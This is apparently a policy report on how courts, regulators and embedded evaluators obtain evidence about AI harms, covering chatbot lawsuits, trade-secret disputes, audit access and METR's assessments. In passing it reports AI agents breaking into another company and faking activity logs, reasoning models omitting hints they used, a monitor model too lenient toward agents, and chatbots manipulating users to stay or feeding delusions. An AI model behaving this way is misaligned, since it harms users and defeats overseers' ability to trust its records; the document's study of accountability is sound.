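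Two sales are planned. Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims the company holds. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the app, the brand, the models and the user accounts, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December. Together the bids equal about six months of the company's losses at the August rate of $8 million to $9 million a month. Families have less reason to pay for years of discovery if they can expect little money.

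The company told creditors in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. Its November contract with the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, depended on a court order that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Buyers of bankrupt companies often ask for this, and without it there might be no buyer. But a new owner with no liability for old conversations would have little reason to search them for harm.

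The sale of Character.AI includes its users' private conversations. In *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, a release from Oregon's Department of Justice, Duncan (2026) reports that the conversations come from more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its data. In *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, Rijo (2026) reports that the company's draft sale contract contained none of them. The signed version added promises by Character.AI about consent and age checks, but they expire when the sale closes.

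In November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) describes their objections, which included information that had not been public. The attorneys general wrote that the data includes risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. They also alleged that Character.AI had told bidders about safety failures and possible legal trouble without telling the court, the states or its users. If so, bidders could learn more about the harm than the officials responsible for stopping it.

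Character.AI had tried to keep the people behind Smirks and Pangs secret, but the judge did make the company name them before the auction as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

Character.AI now says it will not transfer under-18 accounts or their data to the buyer, which was one of the attorneys general's requests. It says it is transferring adult users' information so that they can keep their chat histories, and that this is not a sale to a data broker. The transferred accounts may still include those of children who gave a false age when they signed up.

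The company did not say in its announcement what will happen to the children's data that stays behind. Deleting it would protect the children's privacy but could destroy the best record of what the chatbots told them. Companies are legally required to keep evidence relevant to lawsuits they face or expect, but this company is selling its business and may soon have no staff to do that. A court order to preserve this specific data would be safer.

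### Raine and the other OpenAI cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents looked through his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August.

The parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody intervened. If that is right, OpenAI had the information it needed to intervene. However, the parents' lawyers wrote the complaint before discovery, when they had his chats but not OpenAI's internal logs. The logs would show what the system flagged at the time and whether any employee saw it.

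They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o, the model he used, into one week to launch a day before a Google event in May 2024. The Washington Post had already reported in July 2024, citing unnamed employees, that the tests were rushed into a week. OpenAI told the newspaper that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it hadn't cut corners on safety.

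OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused the user's death and said the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safety measures. It also said that GPT-4o had gone through mental health testing before release. In a blog post, the company said that the family had quoted selectively from his conversations and that it had given the court the full versions under seal.

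Both sides could be accurate about the messages they cite, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still give dangerous answers in between. Sealing the full record reasonably protects a dead teenager's privacy, but it also keeps the public from judging the balance, because they can see only the excerpts each side chose to quote.

Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025. Four concerned people who had killed themselves, and three were brought by people who said ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them. California's courts have coordinated the ChatGPT suits, which puts them before one judge. Coordination helps disclosure because lawyers can take testimony from an OpenAI engineer once and use it in every case. Other plaintiffs can also keep using a document found in one family's case after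 that family settles. In October 2026 OpenAI still faced more than a dozen private suits, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

### Doe v. OpenAI

In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), filed on 9 April, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of her former boyfriend, who stalked her. He had come to believe he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea. She took no part in the conversations at issue. She says GPT-4o rated him "a level 10 in sanity" and produced official-looking psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues.

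Doe alleges that OpenAI had three warnings. On 28 August 2025 the company closed the man's account for activity in a category called "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed and lost, but a day later OpenAI apologised and restored the account. Over the following days he sent its safety team frantic emails, one of which linked to a report that named Doe. On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI herself, asking it to ban him. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

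Doe knows about the August flag only because her stalker, as part of his harassment, secretly copied her on his emails to OpenAI. According to Doe, the company had never publicly disclosed a "Mass Casualty Weapons" classifier. This internal safety category became public through her lawsuit.

The evidence behind her allegations varies a good deal:

| Allegation | What Doe has to support it |
|---|---|
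| OpenAI closed the account over "Mass Casualty Weapons" and restored it the next day | OpenAI's emails to the man |
| An employee looked at threatening conversations and restored the account anyway | An inference from those emails |
| OpenAI received her report and took it seriously in writing | Her email and the company's reply |
| OpenAI then did nothing | She heard nothing more, and he kept using ChatGPT |
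| GPT-4o fed his delusions | Documents he sent her and his own descriptions, but no chat logs |

One weakness in the inference about the employee is that the reviewer could have seen two conversations that Doe cites only if they already existed in August. In her introduction, Doe describes the reviewed account as containing conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". She later explains that she saw those titles in a screenshot the user sent around 25 September, almost a month after the review, and treats them as evidence that he got worse once he had the account back.

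Her lawyers also argue that a dedicated flag "strongly suggests" such content is widespread on ChatGPT. It might be, but a company would also have good reason to build a detector for something very rare if one case could kill thousands of people. The flag could also have been a false alarm about weapons on the account of a man who was dangerous for other reasons. Doe could use discovery to get OpenAI's logs, which could show how common such content is and whether the flag was a false alarm.

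Other parts of her case need no discovery. She compares versions of the instructions OpenAI has published for its models. In July 2022, OpenAI instructed the model to refuse harmful content and reject false premises. By May 2024, she argues, it had replaced this approach with instructions to stay in the conversation, including on mental health. Anyone can check her description against the published versions. Showing whether the change affected what the model said to this man would still require the logs.

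### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

A plaintiff may also have to check whether the defendant's statements about its own records are true. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, after its driver dropped his phone and reached for it. The car hit a parked SUV, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

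According to The Washington Post's August 2025 account of the case, the car sent video and sensor data to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and deleted its own copy. When police and the plaintiffs asked for the data, Tesla said it didn't have it. In 2024 the plaintiffs hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who specialises in Tesla's computers. He recovered the data from a copy of the wrecked car's chip and found signs that the car had uploaded it. Tesla then found the file on its own servers.

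The plaintiffs used the data to show that the car had detected the SUV, a person beside it and the end of the road. Tesla's lawyers told the jury that the company had handled the data badly but had not hidden it. Even if that is true, the case is troubling for anyone who relies on a company's word about its records, because an honest company with poor record-keeping can also wrongly tell an investigator that nothing exists.

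On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer. If it had accepted, there would have been no trial, and the public might never have learned about the missing file. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla has said it will appeal.

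The plaintiffs were lucky that part of the record was on a chip they could examine. A chatbot user's phone holds the conversation, but the company's classifier scores and reviewers' notes exist only on the company's systems. If OpenAI told Doe that it had no record of why it restored the account, she could not check that claim by examining a device.

### What officials can demand

A private plaintiff has to file a complaint before discovery starts, and the complaint must contain enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss. The best facts are often in the company's files, which the plaintiff can't demand until discovery. Most state attorneys general can demand documents and sworn answers during an investigation, before they sue. A company can challenge a demand in court, but it can't insist on seeing proof of wrongdoing before complying.

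Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the commission require companies to answer questions for a general study, even if it suspects no particular violation. On 11 September 2025 the commission sent orders under this section to seven companies that offer companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test for harm before and after release, make money from users' engagement and approve characters, and what they do to protect children.

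The commission put the same questions to seven competitors at once, which no individual family could have done. It can use the answers to compare, for example, how often each company's monitoring detects a suicidal child. The public may wait years for the results. The commission sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. Such reports also leave out trade secrets and usually combine the companies' answers, so readers may learn that some companies barely test for harm, but not which ones.

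States can use a lawsuit they have already filed to ask about newer products. New Mexico sued Meta in 2023 over the safety of children on its social networks, and later demanded records about the company's chatbots. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal messages the state had obtained and filed in court. In the messages, safety staff objected to romantic chatbots that minors could use, and an employee wrote that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. Meta accused the state of choosing misleading excerpts. The leaked standards that Reuters had published five months earlier showed what Meta allowed, but not who had argued against it.

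Officials also have an easier case to prove in some respects. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press, the eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

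A claim that a company misled consumers depends largely on what it told the public and what it knew. The states may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which is the hardest part of a family's case. They also don't need a victim willing to go to court, and an arbitration clause in the user's contract doesn't bind them.

But attorneys general choose their cases too. Most are elected, and a case about children and suicide attracts more attention from voters than one about insurance scores. They usually keep investigations confidential, so the public may never learn of one that ends without a lawsuit. They also settle cases, though a state is freer than a grieving family to insist on publishing its findings.

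### Obstacles to suing

Many harms never get as far as a complaint. Lawyers for injured people in the US usually work for a share of the winnings and pay the costs themselves in the meantime. Roughly speaking, a case is worth taking if

chance of winning × damages × lawyer's share > cost of the case

Suppose a case against a large developer costs $2 million in experts' and lawyers' time, the chance of winning is 20%, and the lawyer's share is a third (invented figures). The damages would have to exceed $30 million for the lawyer to expect a profit. A suit over a death might bring that much, but a suit over bad advice that cost one person a week's wages would not, however many others received the same advice.

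Discovery also exposes plaintiffs' private lives, because the company can demand information too. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked Adam Raine's family for a list of the people at his memorial and for any eulogies and videos. A company that denies causing a suicide has a legitimate interest in what else was happening in the person's life, but some families will decide not to sue rather than face such requests.

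Causation is difficult to prove because the people most at risk from a chatbot were often already at risk. A plaintiff usually has to show that the chatbot was a substantial factor in the harm, not necessarily the only one. In its answer in Raine, OpenAI contests causation by emphasizing his earlier suicidal thoughts. In Doe's case, the harm also depended on the man's choice to stalk her. If a case is inconclusive, the public may learn exactly what a model wrote but remain unsure how much it contributed to the harm.

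Many apps' terms of service send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of to court, and the arbitrator's hearings and files are normally closed. Arbitration also takes time, even for people who win. A Texas family's lawsuit against Character.AI was put on hold during arbitration. By October 2025 the family had won a partial award and was asking the judge to restart the lawsuit, according to Mealey's *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay* (2025). Three months later, the settlements ended the Texas litigation.

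Companies can also argue that the law protects them whatever the facts are. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields websites from most claims over what their users post. The shield may not apply to a chatbot's replies, because the company's own model writes them, but the question isn't settled. The free-speech argument that Judge Conway declined to accept in Garcia is also unsettled, since she ruled only for that stage of the case and no appeals court reviewed her decision. If a higher court accepted either defence, judges could dismiss similar cases before discovery, and the public would see little beyond the complaints.

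The cases that reach court tend to involve a death or another obvious injury, a victim a jury would sympathise with, and a written record that somebody found. A lonely adult who lost his job after a year of talking to a chatbot, and deleted the chats, is much less likely to appear in a court file. The public can therefore learn very little from lawsuits about how common such harms are, even when a few of them are documented in detail.

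### Mobley v. Workday

Lawsuits can reveal a harm spread across many people if the law lets those people combine their claims. Derek Mobley sued the hiring software company Workday after more than 100 rejections in a row. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he had applied. The timing suggests that a computer made the decision, but it doesn't show why he was rejected.

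His own record could never have proved discrimination. Suppose that equally qualified younger applicants succeed 3% of the time and older ones 2% (invented figures), and treat each application as independent. The chance of 100 rejections in a row is then

0.97^100 ≈ 5% for a younger applicant

0.98^100 ≈ 13% for an older one

If the software disadvantages older people, his run of rejections is less than three times as likely as it would be if he were treated like a younger applicant. That is weak evidence, and many younger people would have the same run. With 10,000 applications from each group, the expected number of successes is 300 for younger applicants and 200 for older ones. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 45, so it would be very unlikely to explain a gap of 100. Someone would still have to check that the two groups were equally qualified.

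A plaintiff can get data on that scale through discovery. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. Without that ruling he might have had to sue more than 100 employers separately, each of which held a small part of the data. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could ask to join. Workday told the court that employers using its software had rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned.

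Combining claims can also make a lawsuit worth the expense. If a claim over an unfair rejection is worth $50,000, no lawyer would spend $2 million pursuing it alone. At the same amount per person, the claims of the roughly 15,000 people who have joined would total $750 million.

Workday has asked the judge not to let the applicants continue the case as a group, arguing that employers set up its software differently. If the judge agrees, each applicant would have to pursue the case alone, with a record of rejections that looks much like ordinary bad luck.

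## Commercial secrecy and levels of outside access

The code and hiring data that could decide *Mobley v. Workday* are also part of what Workday sells. Companies usually object that such material is a trade secret when an opponent in a lawsuit requests it. The objection often limits who may see the material and where, but it seldom keeps the material out of a civil case altogether.

### What trade-secret law protects

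In US law, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. The owner doesn't have to register it, and protection lasts as long as the information stays secret.

A frontier model's weights easily fit this definition. Training them can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and anyone with a copy could run the model. A company that posts its weights online gives up the protection. Training data fits only in part, because many of the web pages in it are public, but the choice of pages and their proportions may be secret. Unpublished source code usually qualifies. System prompts are a weaker case, since users can often get a model to repeat them.

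Test results, even bad ones, can qualify as trade secrets because a competitor who knows which approaches failed can avoid trying them. A company can therefore claim secrecy for results showing that its own product is harmful.

Trade secret law forbids taking or revealing a secret by improper means, such as theft or a breach of confidence. Revealing a secret to obey a court order isn't improper. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects a person who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. The act doesn't mention outside evaluators, so it would give little protection to an employee who shared secrets with one such as METR. OpenAI's October dismissals involved a dispute over this kind of disclosure.

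The US Supreme Court observed in 1979 that no absolute privilege covers trade secrets. In a typical civil dispute, the company first has to show that the material is secret and that disclosure would be harmful. The other side then has to show that the material is relevant and necessary to its case. If both succeed, the judge looks for a way to disclose the material that limits the harm.

### How courts limit the damage

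Courts usually protect commercial secrets with a protective order that sets several levels of secrecy. Material marked "confidential" may go to the parties themselves, while only outside lawyers and approved experts may read material marked "attorneys' eyes only". The company that discloses the material can object to an expert who also works for a competitor. Anyone who breaks the order can be punished for contempt of court.

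Judges often prefer that experts inspect source code and training data on a secured computer. The computer has no internet connection, and the expert may have to leave their phone outside and can copy or print only a little. This protects the secret, but the other side may control the computer that holds the expert's work. In November 2024, lawyers for The New York Times and other newspapers told a court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the results of the lawyers' searches through its training data. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original file names and folders, so the lawyers couldn't rely on it to trace how OpenAI had used the newspapers' articles. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI denied losing any files and blamed a change that the newspapers had asked it to make to the machines.

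When the records are too numerous to hand over, a judge can order a sample. If secret material ends up in a court filing, the judge can black out a few lines instead of sealing the whole document.

### The 20 million ChatGPT logs

The newspapers' case against OpenAI produced the largest known order of this kind. It is one of 16 copyright lawsuits that the federal courts combined in New York (National Law Review, 2026). The newspapers say people use ChatGPT to produce text that copies their articles, and they wanted to inspect how people do this. They first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang considered the sample small compared with the "tens of billions" of records OpenAI stores.

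OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. In its objections of 24 November 2025, OpenAI (2025) argued that the newspapers themselves conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with their claims. On that figure, fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million are relevant:

20,000,000 × 0.0001 = 2,000

OpenAI also objected to the burden of preparing the whole sample and to the loss of privacy for users uninvolved in the dispute. Each log is a complete conversation, which can reveal much more about a person than a single question.

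Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample on 7 November and refused to reconsider in December. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she found OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy would be at risk with identifying details removed and a protective order in place. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he rejected the privacy objection and OpenAI's proposal to search for the relevant conversations itself.

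The newspapers need the apparently irrelevant conversations to measure how common copying is. With only the search results, they would know how many copied passages OpenAI had found, but not how many a different search would have found. The logs are also relevant to OpenAI's defences, one of which, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*, is that the Times manipulated its evidence. If ordinary users rarely receive newspaper text, that supports OpenAI's view that the examples in the complaint are unrepresentative.

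The privacy objection was still serious. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million search queries after replacing its users' names with numbers, and New York Times reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. But AOL had put its file on the open internet, while OpenAI's logs are for attorneys' eyes only, so the newspapers' reporters can't browse them.

A similar sample could be valuable in a lawsuit about harm. If one conversation in 100,000 included a reply that encouraged self-harm (an invented rate), a random sample of 20 million would contain about 200 such conversations. If reviewers could find them all, they could estimate the rate to within about 14%. The lawyers would then know a rate that no researcher or regulator has been able to measure, but the protective order would normally stop them from disclosing it.

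### Loomis, Houston and Pickett

Courts had faced secret algorithms before chatbots, with very different outcomes.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. At sentencing, the judge considered a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. Loomis received six years in prison. He argued that he couldn't challenge the score because the program's maker, Northpointe, kept its method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. The court reasoned that he could check the answers and records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also required written warnings to accompany future scores, including one about the secrecy. The warnings could make judges more sceptical, but they wouldn't help Loomis find a mistake in his own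 score.

Houston's school district used scores from the company SAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The scores estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and neither the teachers nor the district could reproduce them. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers take their due process claim to trial. He wrote that if a public agency's secret algorithm denies people a fair process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify, but no one found out which scores had been wrong.

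*State v. Pickett* (2021) opened the program itself to inspection. Prosecutors in New Jersey had charged Corey Pickett with murder, partly on the strength of TrueAllele, software that estimates whether a person's DNA is in a mixture from several people. Its maker offered the defence an inspection on strict terms, including handwritten notes only and liability of $1 million for a leak. It also argued that reading the code would be impractical. At ten lines an hour, the 170,000 lines would take one person eight and a half years:

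170,000 lines ÷ 10 lines an hour ÷ 2,000 working hours a year = 8.5 years

The appeals court ordered access to the code and related documents under a protective order. An expert can concentrate on the parts of the code that affect the result and doesn't need to read every line. The court also gave weight to errors that outsiders had found in other DNA programs after seeing the programs' code.

Some of the difference comes from how much each case depended on the software. TrueAllele produced evidence of guilt, while COMPAS was one of several considerations at sentencing. The Houston district could stop using its scores, but a prosecutor who needs the DNA evidence won't want to give it up.

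### Wexler's argument and the companies' reply

Some courts have protected trade secrets more strongly in criminal cases than in civil ones. In 2015 a California appeals court let TrueAllele's maker withhold the code from a man facing a murder charge. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues that criminal courts should not recognise a trade-secret privilege.

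She points out that trade-secret law exists to stop unfair competition, and a defendant who wants to check the evidence isn't a business competitor. Protective orders already limit leaks, and business rivals rely on them in patent suits, so it is odd to give a person facing prison less access than a competitor would get. She also expects companies to overuse the privilege, because it is easy to claim and the defence can't easily disprove the claim without seeing the material.

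The case of New York City's DNA software supports her argument. In 2016 a federal judge let a defence expert study the code, and he found an undisclosed function that discarded some of the data. The city's laboratory stood by its results. A protective order kept the expert from discussing the details publicly until 2017, when the judge lifted it at the request of ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation. The function might have stayed unknown if the judge hadn't granted access to the code, and only the people in that case would have known about it if she hadn't later lifted the order.

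Companies reply that a protective order works only if people obey it. An expert who has seen a clever training method can't forget it, and may later advise a competitor. A company that expects courts to open its work to others may also invest less in it. Companies worry about security too, because each additional copy of a secret gives attackers another chance to steal it. Attackers also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* describe two incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the second, they probed METR's systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

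The security argument for limiting outside access is strongest for model weights, because they are very valuable and a leak can't be undone. Even for weights, it is a better reason to inspect them on the developer's own computers than to refuse inspection. The argument is much weaker for a four-year-old email about whether to launch a product, which would embarrass the developer but be of little use to a competitor.

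### From queries to training records

Investigators can sometimes test a system without seeing inside it. Northpointe kept the formula for its COMPAS risk scores secret, but in 2016 ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among those who didn't reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe answered that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both findings can be correct when the groups' overall rates of reoffending differ.

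Outsiders usually need more access to find the causes of a failure. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) compares what auditors can do at different levels of access.

A tester with black-box access, who can only send queries and read the answers, can establish that the current system gives a harmful answer to a certain message, but not why it does so or what an older version told someone last year. Rare failures are also easy to miss.

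**Reduced safeguards.** If the developer switches off the filters around a model, testers can study the model's behaviour without them. After a harmful reply, this can show whether the model tends to produce such text or whether a filter failed to catch a rare instance. It doesn't show what customers saw, because they had the filters on.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer. Developers often show users only a summary, partly to stop competitors from training on the full version. The full record might show that a model recognised a user's distress and kept flattering him. But models can leave out what influenced them. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted hints in test questions. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. A worrying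 line in the record is therefore useful evidence of a problem, but a record without one is only weak evidence that the model behaved well.

**Weights.** With white-box access, testers can calculate, with less guesswork, which small changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful reply. They can examine patterns inside the model and alter them to see whether its behaviour changes. They can also train the model a little further to check for hidden dangerous abilities. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers could allow this work through a secure interface, without handing over the weights. Even so, the weights don't show why a company trained the model as it did, and researchers can interpret only part of what is inside the model.

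**Training records and internal documents** can reveal what a developer rewarded, which warnings it received and who approved the release. After the Hugging Face breach, METR proposed letting investigators run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* adds the more expensive step of retraining a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

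The amount of material can become an obstacle at this level. METR and Redwood Research used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, at OpenAI's prices, to study the breach. A GPT-5.6 model had taken part in the attack, and they also relied heavily on a GPT-5.6 model to read the transcripts. They found that its readings tended to be too favorable to the agents.

A higher level of access doesn't always include the levels below it. Reuters learned from a leaked document, without access to the model's weights, that Meta had approved romantic chats with children. A researcher with only the weights could have studied the chatbot for years without learning of this approval.

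### Was a chatbot trained to prolong conversations?

Suppose a former user claims that a company trained its chatbot to keep people talking. The user is claiming that the chatbot prolongs conversations, that its training caused this, and that the company intended it.

Outsiders can test how a companion chatbot responds when a user says goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues studied 1,200 goodbyes on six companion apps. In about two-fifths of them, the chatbot discouraged the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. One app, designed for wellbeing, never did this in the study, so the behaviour is avoidable.

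The other two parts require the company's records. All the results in this table are invented.

| Evidence | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 test goodbyes to the released chatbot | 300 replies try to keep the user talking | The chatbot tries to prolong conversations |
| The same test without the system prompt | 290 | The prompt is not the main cause |
| The same test on a copy saved before the last stage of training | 50 | The last stage caused most of the behaviour |
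| The scoring rules for that stage | A bonus for longer conversations | Training rewarded length directly |
| The same stage repeated without the bonus | 60 | The bonus caused most of the increase |
| Staff messages about the bonus | "This should raise time in the app" | The company meant to prolong conversations |

Chance can't plausibly explain the rise from 50 to 300, since random variation would rarely move the difference by more than about 30. Together, the scoring rules and the repeated training would show whether the company trained the chatbot to prolong conversations, and the staff messages would show whether it did so on purpose.

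The scoring rules might instead contain no bonus for length, only a reward for users' "thumbs up". If people tend to approve of replies that invite another message, training could still teach the chatbot to keep them talking. The company could then truthfully deny that it set out to prolong conversations, even though the user was right that training had this effect. Something similar seems to have happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which was trained partly on users' ratings and turned out to be sycophantic.

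Testing goodbyes costs little. Repeating a stage of training for a large model could cost millions of dollars, so a court might accept weaker evidence from a smaller model trained the same way. The comparison in the third row is cheaper, but only if the company kept the earlier copy.

### Retired models and deleted logs

Companies often have no general duty to keep old models. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, while families were suing over what the model had told their relatives. Once a developer withdraws a model completely, outsiders can no longer test it. The evidence survives as long as the developer keeps the weights, which a court can order. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

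An investigator who has a model's weights may not be able to reproduce a conversation, because the replies also depended on the system prompt, the filters, and whatever the app had stored about the user from earlier chats. If the company didn't save these, the investigator can run the right model and still get different answers.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model that had carried out most of the attack. METR and Redwood Research couldn't question the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the most direct test of why the model had broken into another company. OpenAI could reverse the decision.

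OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it. If a user deletes his chats on 1 March and dies on 10 April, and his family first suspects the chatbot in June, the conversations will already be gone from both his phone and the company's servers.

The duty to keep evidence begins only when a company reasonably expects a lawsuit. If the company then loses records because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and they can't be replaced, a federal judge can order measures to repair the damage. The harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to assume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company, require proof that the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A company that routinely deleted records before anyone complained usually faces no penalty.

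Keeping every chat can also put users' privacy at risk. In May 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had erased. Law360 reports that Judge Stein kept the order in place in June despite OpenAI's objection on privacy grounds. The duty to keep new chats ended that September. A narrower rule could require companies to keep only the conversations their own systems had flagged as dangerous, but it would lose the records of harms those systems had missed.

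AI agents may also tamper with evidence, as OpenAI's agents did when they faked their activity logs. In October 2026, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as their most critical security systems.

Under California's SB 53, large frontier developers may redact their published safety frameworks and risk summaries to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The attorney general could therefore still obtain passages that the public never saw. The state's annual summary of incidents must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack.

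The EU AI Act gives officials more access but also binds them to confidentiality. The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model and ask for access to it, including its source code. Article 78 requires officials to protect the trade secrets they receive, with exceptions such as disclosures that expose wrongdoing in the public interest. A regulator could therefore work out why a model harmed someone, using evidence that the injured person never sees.

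### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, the two largest American AI developers have let some outsiders see much more than a court or regulator normally sees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had received access like an employee's. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can read that information and tell the public what they conclude from it.

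Six METR staff have Anthropic equipment and desks, and can use much the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions within categories set in advance. Anthropic also decides which passages fall into those categories, so how much it can redact depends partly on its own judgment.

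OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

METR's first major report under the Anthropic arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerned how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers know this only because METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

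Still, without this access the public could not have learned that Anthropic's public statement about its research pace, though defensible, sounded more confident than its private one. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

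Earlier redactions were smaller. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) records that the public version of Anthropic's February risk report omitted five passages. For a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the full text and assessed whether it agreed with the company's reasons for each kind of redaction. A reviewer who has seen everything can at least warn readers if a company is calling bad news a trade secret to hide it. That works less well when the redactions cover most of the evidence, because readers then have to trust the reviewer's judgment on nearly everything.

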